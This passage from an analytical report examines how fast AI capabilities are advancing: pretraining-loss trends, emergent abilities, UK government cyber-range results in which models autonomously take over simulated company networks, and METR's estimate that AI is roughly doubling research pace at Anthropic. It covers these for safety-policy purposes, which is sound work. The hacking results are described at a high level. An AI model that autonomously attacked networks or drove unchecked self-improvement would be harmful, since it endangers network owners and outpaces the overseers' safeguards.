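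One possibility is that AI models have started to do the research that improves pretraining. METR has studied whether this is happening at Anthropic. It is plausible for work on data in particular. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could simply run experiments to test many such data improvements. If so, AI agents could now be working through them faster than people did. But Pachocki writes that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in 2027, which suggests that the largest effect of this kind hadn't arrived when the loss began to fall.

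The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that METR neglected a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, almost exactly when METR's lines meet, it finished a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply its backlog of ideas to unused computing power that had been building up, and train several larger models in quick succession. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't insist that it is true.

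The early figures give some support to the idea that OpenAI is catching up after a stall. Its loss fell by 0.08 in about a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Had it kept falling at that rate, it would now be near 0.6, but even after this year's sharp drop it is well above that. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and there is no reason to expect early gains to continue at a constant rate.

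The measurement could also account for part of the pattern. The test text is code, so adding more code to a model's training data will lower its loss even if the model improves little at anything else. Patel and Han declined to compare their own models by loss on a fixed text because the models' training data varied. OpenAI admits that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it.

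Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, may also have distorted the trend. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If the new one cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before will have a loss about 5% higher. GPT-4's 0.91 would become 0.96. This could have made the flat years look flatter than they were, but it can't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

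Anthropic's curve is the best evidence that the acceleration is not purely an artefact, because Anthropic measures loss on different data from OpenAI. Its pace has roughly doubled, with loss falling by about 0.020 a year up to Mythos Preview and about 0.043 a year since. The change therefore seems to be real at both companies. A backlog released all at once could well explain why OpenAI's curve bends much more sharply. More computing power alone does not explain Anthropic's faster pace. 机器之心 quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released this year used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and often far less.

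OpenAI could settle much of this with data it already has. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If the recent models fall on the old line, OpenAI just trained bigger ones. If they fall below it, the methods or the data improved, and a dated record of whether staff or AI agents found each improvement would help show who was responsible. OpenAI could also test for an artefact by scoring all 13 models on a larger sample that includes ordinary prose, and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. If gw is right about a backlog, the curve should flatten within a few model generations as the backlog runs out, whereas AI-assisted research should keep the curve steep or make it steeper.

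### What this does to a margin based on past progress

The developer in the earlier example needs nineteen months to test, decide and build its safeguards. Late in 2025 it sets a margin of 24 points, based on the ECI trend of 15 points a year. Scores then start rising by 29 points a year, so the margin lasts just under ten months and the safeguards arrive about nine months late. This happens without any single model jumping the whole margin, since the largest step in Anthropic's recent series was 6 points, a quarter of the margin.

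A margin set in pretraining loss would have done far worse. To cover nineteen months of progress at the old rate of 0.022 a year, it would have to be 0.035. At the 2026 rate, that margin would last less than three months, and the step from GPT-6.2 Astra to OpenAI's unreleased model, a drop of 0.029, would use up most of it. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about a year and a half at the old rate and ten weeks at the 2026 rate.

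If the fall happened because OpenAI was catching up, its pace should ease, and a margin based on 2026 would be wider than necessary for a while. But any company with a stalled training programme and spare chips could later catch up in the same way, and outsiders would see a flat curve until it did. A few years without a large jump are therefore weak evidence that the next model will be a small step.

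A more cautious developer would use the fastest recent trend and add the largest recent step. With Anthropic's figures, that gives a margin of 52 points, 46 for nineteen months of growth and 6 for the step. If the dangerous threshold were 186.3, the score of Anthropic's November model, the warning would have to come at about 134. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached that score in October 2024.

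## Why one dangerous ability can jump while average progress looks smooth

GPT-6 Astra got the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Artificial Analysis's composite of general benchmarks. But on the hardest hacking test the British government has built, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished.

A capability threshold concerns one ability, such as hacking, whereas the trends in the last section mostly combine many. If an index averages twenty tests and only one measures hacking, a model that goes from failing that test completely to passing it perfectly gains only five points. Epoch's index, though not a plain average, can also hide a jump in one ability. It gives each model a single ability score, θ, so if a model is much better at hacking than at everything else, the formula treats the difference as noise.

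### Small gains per step, large gains on long tasks

Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and any failed step ruins it. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack with probability *p*⁵⁰. Raising *p* from 90% to 99% therefore raises the chance of completing the attack from about 0.5% to about 61%.

The table shows five imaginary models, each of which fails half as often per step as the one before.

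| Model | Success per step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| B | 95% | 77% | 8% |
| C | 97.5% | 88% | 28% |
| D | 98.75% | 94% | 53% |
| E | 99.4% | 97% | 73% |

A benchmark of short tasks would show progress slowing down just as long attacks began to work.

Real models can also correct their mistakes. If model A still failed 10% of its steps on the first try but learned to correct nine out of ten of those failures, its effective failure rate would drop to 1% per step, and its success rate on the long attack would rise from 0.5% to 61%.

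The steps of a real attack aren't equally hard. One step that a model can't do will hide how good it is at the steps after it. When a later model gets past that step, all those hidden skills become usable in an attack at once.

Testers can easily miss the early part of this rise. If they give model A ten attempts at the 50-step attack, they have a 95% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 40% chance of at least one success.

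### The argument about emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues claimed that language models suddenly acquire some abilities, which they called emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that smaller models did no better than chance on certain tasks, including some that needed several steps of reasoning, and that performance rose sharply once model size or training compute passed a certain point. If dangerous abilities appear this way, testing a current model reveals little about whether the next one will have them.

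Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be an artifact of harsh scoring. Many of the tests gave credit only for exactly right answers. A model must get every digit of a long number right to earn that credit, so the same arithmetic applies as in the 50-step attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues used smoother scores, such as the probability a model gave to the correct tokens, the improvement looked gradual.

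*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a compact version of the argument. Let *Z*ₛ be a continuous score for a model of scale *s*, and let τ be the score it needs to pass. The benchmark records only the pass rate:

*A*ₛ = P(*Z*ₛ > τ)

Even if *Z*ₛ rises slowly and steadily, *A*ₛ can go from almost zero to almost one over a short stretch around τ.

Right-or-wrong marking explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this explanation on two sets of multiple-choice exams, including the widely used MMLU. The researchers replaced right-or-wrong marking with the probability that the model gave to the correct choice, and then with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. Performance on all three measures still began to improve only after pretraining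 loss had fallen below a certain level.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes how Schaeffer and colleagues defined a jump. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have fallen short of their cutoff for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, where it finds breaks that the choice of score doesn't explain.

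Chance also plays a part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to do addition and tested them on longer numbers, changing only the random seed between training runs. The models fell into two clusters, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't, even when scored on a continuous scale. Large models may behave differently, but if the result carries over to them, a developer could see one model fail a test for a dangerous ability and another from a near-identical training run pass it.

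The mirage argument offers little reassurance for safety commitments because the harm, like the scoring, is often all-or-nothing. An intruder either takes over the network or doesn't, even if its reliability at each step has been rising smoothly for years. All-or-nothing scoring is then the right way to measure the danger, even though it is a poor way to predict it.

A smoother score can give warning only if testers chose it beforehand and measured it on earlier models. Testers who had recorded step-by-step results for models A and B could see that the failure rate had halved and predict that model C would complete about 28% of long attacks. Testers who had recorded only completed attacks might have only zeros, and calculating the smoother score after model C's release would be too late. Testers would also need to know roughly how many steps a real attack takes, because a 97.5% success rate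 per step is alarming if an attack takes 20 steps but harmless if it takes 500.

### Predicting a task from smaller models

Researchers have made progress on this kind of forecast, mostly in mathematics and exam questions. The usual method is to train several small models, plot their scores against training compute and extend the curve. This often fails. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, cite a 2025 finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of such curves extrapolate reliably. The method can't be used when every small model scores zero, because the scores show no trend to extend.

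Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, test models that would otherwise score zero by showing them part of a worked solution, for instance with half the words hidden, and measuring how their scores change with the amount shown. In one family of models, scores without help on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed at the noise level until training compute reached 10²² operations. With half of each solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%.

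More help turned out to act much like a bigger model, so a single curve can cover both. In its simplest form, the predicted score is

σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃)

where *C* is the logarithm of training compute, *H* is the amount of help and the βs are constants fitted to the small models. Setting *H* to zero then predicts how a large model will do unaided. In a variant where a stronger model influenced each word of the answer, models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations were enough to forecast the score of one trained with a thousand times as much to within 3 percentage points. The ordinary method missed by 13. Across all the model families and benchmarks they report, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

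Patel and Reddy's team used a different smooth score. They ran each model on an expert's solution and recorded, among other things, how highly it ranked the token that the expert wrote next. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the right next step highly. These measurements roughly halved the error in forecasting a model's later accuracy from early in its training, over an 18-fold increase in compute. They also ranked 18 reasoning models in close to the right order on tasks not used in the fitting, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

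A safety team could use either method today for a dangerous skill that people can test with questions and worked answers. Hacking a network is harder to test this way because it takes hundreds of actions in an environment that responds, and van Adrichem and colleagues leave such long tasks to future work. Post-training adds more uncertainty. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), models trained with similar compute can differ widely because post-training draws out abilities in some that stay hidden in others.

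Pretraining loss is easier to forecast than the abilities a model will have at a given loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that the relationship between loss and ability varies widely from task to task and is stable only while the mix of training data stays the same. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a post, reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

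### Hacking tests from April to December 2026

The best record of a jump in a dangerous ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before and after release. It runs models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and take over without human help.

In April, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success on The Last Ones, the institute's cyber range. The range has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole company network, and the institute estimates that they would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had never finished it.

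The institute had also counted completed steps, the kind of smoother score that forecasters need. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. By that measure, Mythos Preview was a sizeable improvement on a model that already completed half the steps on average, so its result was much less surprising.

A few weeks later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* records that it also beat Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems. The earlier version had got stuck on the range's ordinary office network, so its test didn't show how well it could handle the industrial part.

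Both ranges were easy targets in important ways. The institute gave the models network access at the start, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. So the institute built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers spent five months on it, followed standard defensive practice and, unlike in the earlier ranges, did not deliberately leave a way in.

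| Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Cooling Tower | none |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
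| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models beat the new cyber range the first time the institute used it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

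The conditions still favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated controls but no security team watching, and that it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access than the institute intended, though no login details. Their lack of internet access would have made the job harder. The institute thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

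Some of the jump from no successes to all successes probably reflects how small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long task. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve attempts. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would fail all twelve about 7% of the time, and a model that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed in all twelve equally often. If the attack had 50 equally difficult steps, those overall success rates would correspond to 96.8% and 99.6% per step. That change is much smaller, but even on this cautious reading, the failure rate per step would still have fallen about sevenfold between two models released within months of each other.

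The Astra models may also have got past a step that stopped earlier models. The institute saw them form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before. On a network with no planted weakness, a model that can only apply known techniques may make no progress, however reliably it applies them.

The change was uneven even within hacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%. Its score on evading detection barely changed, at 52% compared with 51%. Zero Energy had no defenders to hide from, so it didn't test that skill. The jump might well have been smaller against an alert security team.

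### Which companies had a cyber threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High, and released it in July. In August, OpenAI's preliminary finding on Astra triggered extra safeguards.

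The institute thinks its results support the Critical rating, mainly on the second criterion. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. The meaning of the threshold therefore depends largely on how hardened a target has to be, and a developer that waited for success against a fully staffed security team would have acted later.

Anthropic appears to have had no formal cyber threshold when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, five days after version 3.1 of its policy took effect. In its published change log, Anthropic discusses thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automating AI research, but not for hacking. Two of the six tripwires that Karnofsky proposed in 2024 concerned hacking, so the danger was already known.

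Anthropic held the model back anyway. The Decoder reported in April that only about 50 companies could use it, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes an accompanying initiative worth more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software. The evidence suggests this decision was discretionary. Under version 3.1, the company was explicitly free to pause development, or take similar measures, even when the policy didn't require it.

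This worked quickly, and it spared Anthropic from having to decide in advance exactly how good at hacking a model must be before the company limits access to it. But a company that restricts one model by choice can also choose not to restrict the next, and it has made no promise that outsiders can hold it to. A law such as S.B. 53 also can't enforce a threshold that a framework doesn't contain.

Other developers were close behind. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 also succeeded three times on The Last Ones, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview. One company's restraint probably gave defenders only weeks or months to fix their software.

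### Autonomy and biology over the same months

The AI Security Institute also estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer's safety margin for hacking would run out 1.7 times as fast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far outperformed even the faster trend.

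Progress in software engineering, the usual measure of how well models work on their own, has been much steadier. The institute calculates from METR's data that software time horizons at the same success rate have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview, which broke the trend in hacking, shortens that only to 4.0 months, so the model was almost exactly on trend in this related skill.

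The comparison is imperfect because the two organisations used different tasks and slightly different sets of models. Mythos Preview also completed all six of the longest tasks in the institute's hacking suite, so its limit is unknown. But the direction of the difference fits the results on the ranges.

Anthropic's models also approached its threshold for automated research without any obvious jump. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, which is the ability to fully do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

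Biology is the hardest of these areas to track because Anthropic's models already pass most of the quick tests, so further gains may not show up in the scores. Hacking ability jumped between April and December. Biological ability may have risen slowly over the same period, or it may also have jumped without anyone noticing.

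## When AI speeds up AI research

Hacking and biology are dangerous skills in themselves, while skill at AI research matters to a safety commitment because it shortens the time a company has to prepare for every other danger.

AI companies usually give a new model to their own researchers before anyone outside can use it. The model writes code, runs experiments and looks for faults in training runs, so the researchers can try more ideas each month. Some of those ideas improve the next model, which arrives sooner and does more of the work. If this doubles the pace of progress, a company that tests its models every six months will see as much progress between tests as it used to see in a year.

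### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest outside look at this loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

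METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

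METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. On its central figures, AI assistance would be adding about 70% to the old pace, and everything else about 20%. METR thinks other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Nobody outside can check that 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, but the public is left relying on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

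Some of the visible evidence suggests causes other than AI. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI also fits the public scores, though the redacted evidence may rule it out.

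Outsiders would have had trouble seeing that progress had sped up. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose at their old pace. That argument is much harder to believe when the unreleased models are included.

### How much of the research the models do

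In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It grades each kind of research task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously.

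The method's obvious weakness is that it relies on Claude to assess Claude's own contribution. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. If the grader is too generous, the 26% is too high. A constant bias would matter less for the trend, because it would also have inflated the February figure.

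Research also takes judgement about which experiments to run. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this judgement separately from coding skill. On eight AI research tasks, the model under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each task was the baseline. A model that needs 10 hours of computation to reach a score that took the expert 20 hours has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

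Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But progress in final scores, regardless of the computation used, has not accelerated, with a doubling time of 14.6 months over the whole period. Models have become much quicker at reaching a good answer, while their best answers have improved at the old rate. A company short of chips for experiments still gains a lot, because it can move on to the next problem sooner.

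TasteVal's tasks have quick feedback and a single score to improve. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a more open-ended problem. Models wrote research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and these were compared with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the human research communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

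OpenAI's figures are just as uneven. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failing 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

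In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He calculates that benchmark scores imply models can complete tasks, at an 80% success rate, that are 33 times as long as OpenAI sees internally and 41 times as long as Google sees. Critics reply that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, or that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. The second claim is hard to test because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

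All of this is consistent with METR's estimate, because models can double a company's pace without being able to replace its researchers. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### Thresholds set as a rate of progress

A test of whether a model can replace a researcher would therefore have missed most of what METR measured. METR (2026) had made a similar criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR also found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, and that Anthropic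 had counted a missing answer as a no.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. One requires models skilled enough to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic would consider to have happened if "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". Progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

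In the footnotes, doubling means as much progress in one year as the baseline would produce in two. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so at double the rate it would grow 81-fold. An "extended" rate is one that held for at least three model generations.

Other companies also base thresholds on the rate of AI progress. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement by producing a gain like that from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and also gives a leading one, a research agent better than any human scientist. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a level at which the use of AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates.

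A threshold based on the rate of AI progress captures the acceleration companies fear, however models cause it. But a company can confirm that rate only after it has lasted for a while.

Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year. Suppose also that a comparison between two models can be wrong by 5.5 points either way, roughly the uncertainty Epoch reported for o1's lead over o1-mini. Growth at 2 times the old rate and at 1.5 times the old rate would differ by 7.5 points a year, so it would take almost nine months for the difference to exceed the error. If the pace really has doubled, models will by then have made about as much progress as they used to make in eighteen months. Scores from more models would help, but METR had a year of them and still got an interval with 2 well inside it.

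Anthropic had the same problem in August. In its public risk report that month, it described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the central estimate was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

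METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published that view on 5 November, the same week that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic already meets it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

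Sixteen weeks passed between the date of those models and METR's review, and people still disagreed about the answer. In the margin formula, that time counts towards *E*, the delay for interpreting results. At double the old pace, sixteen weeks brings as much progress as more than seven months did before.

The words "or expect" allow Anthropic to act before the evidence is complete, and the condition about automation requires only plausibility. But acting early depends on forecasts, which can be too low. Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it might make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

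### Whether progress will keep accelerating

If AI progress doubles in speed and then holds steady, a company can measure the new rate and adjust to it. That won't work if the rate keeps rising.

Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months to develop. Each generation speeds up research enough to cut the time a given amount of work takes by 40%, but the next generation needs 50% more work because the easiest ideas have been used. Development time is then multiplied by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 with each generation, falling to 10.8 months and then 9.7. If each generation needed 80% more work instead, the multiplier would be 1.08, and development time would grow to about 13 months and then 14, even though AI helped more every time.

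Cotra thinks AI's help must already be very large. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year. To reach 81-fold growth while compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If research output is proportional to the square root of labour and to the square root of experimental compute, tripling output with the same chips takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, she puts the necessary increase in labour at four to nine times.

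She then raises this to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12. This is weak support for her estimate, because METR warned in its review of the February report that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. The estimate also depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If output rose in proportion to labour alone, the same threefold increase would need only three times the labour.

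Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into stages and asks how METR's findings should change our view of each.

- **From better models to more research labour.** A moderate rise in capability scores seems to have produced a large increase in useful labour, so he now considers this link much stronger than he had thought.
- **From more labour to more research.** If a shortage of chips for experiments were already a hard limit, extra labour would have achieved little. A doubled pace counts against that view, but compute could still become the limit later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case progress would slow unless training runs kept growing.
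- **From more research to better models.** Part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier than before. Davidson therefore thinks that research effort pays off slightly better than he had assumed.

He concludes that the evidence favours continued acceleration but "still could go either way". He is more confident that full automation will come sooner than he had expected. He estimates that it would make progress two to three times as fast, even if that speedup did not lead to further acceleration.

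When Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool, its probability that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive. It assumes that the three-month doubling continues and that judgement on eight short tasks carries over to frontier research.

By contrast, Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential. He argues that an intelligence explosion needs a closed loop in which models keep improving themselves, larger gains from each new model, and no friction that builds up along the way. He thinks friction will prevent these conditions from being met, and that adding compute and agents to a problem produces more loss and repetition. He borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen,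 who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

The friction he describes in most detail is that agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's test loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when the model mustn't get worse at other things.

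METR's findings don't refute him. In March he predicted a year or more of rapid progress, and faster progress can still be linear. TasteVal measures the kind of narrow optimisation he already expected models to do well, and the IdeaTaste results look more like his account of where they struggle. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

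A second increase in slope would be better evidence than anything published so far. dprkay suspects that one has already happened, and that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached double the old pace. The scores are too noisy to confirm this or rule it out.

### How often a developer would have to test

The developer in the earlier example tests every six months and takes one month to decide and twelve to build its safeguards, so it needs a margin worth nineteen months of progress. If it halts development at the warning, it needs only seven months' worth. The table keeps both margins fixed and shows how often the developer would have to test at different speeds of progress, including METR's estimates.

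| Pace compared with before | How long the 19-month margin lasts | Longest test interval if development continues | Longest test interval if development halts (7-month margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.1 | 17.3 months | 4.3 months | 5.4 months |
| 1.4 | 13.6 months | 0.6 months | 4 months |
| 1.9 | 10 months | none is short enough | 2.7 months |
| 2.0 | 9.5 months | none is short enough | 2.5 months |
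| 2.9 | 6.6 months | none is short enough | 1.4 months |

For the developer that halts, doubling the pace cuts the interval by more than half, from 6 months to 2.5, because the decision still takes a month. For the developer that continues, no amount of testing is enough once the pace exceeds about 1.5 times the old one, because deciding and building take 13 months and the margin runs out sooner than that, even if the warning comes on the first possible day.

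If Davidson's loop strengthens, these figures overstate how long the margins last. For example, if the pace is already double and doubles again over the following year, the larger margin lasts about seven and a half months instead of nine and a half. A developer that based its margin on its current pace would therefore set it too small, even if it measured that pace perfectly.

The same models could also speed up testing and safeguard development. If AI halved every delay while doubling the pace of progress, the old margin would be just wide enough. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher will also be an automated safety researcher, but models may not be equally good at both jobs. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with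 an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Trials that need human volunteers or laboratory work are also hard to speed up.

If AI doubles the pace of progress but cuts the time for building safeguards by only a third, from twelve months to eight, deciding and building take nine months in total. The margin then lasts nine and a half months, so the developer has to test every two weeks.

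## What a model gains after it has been tested

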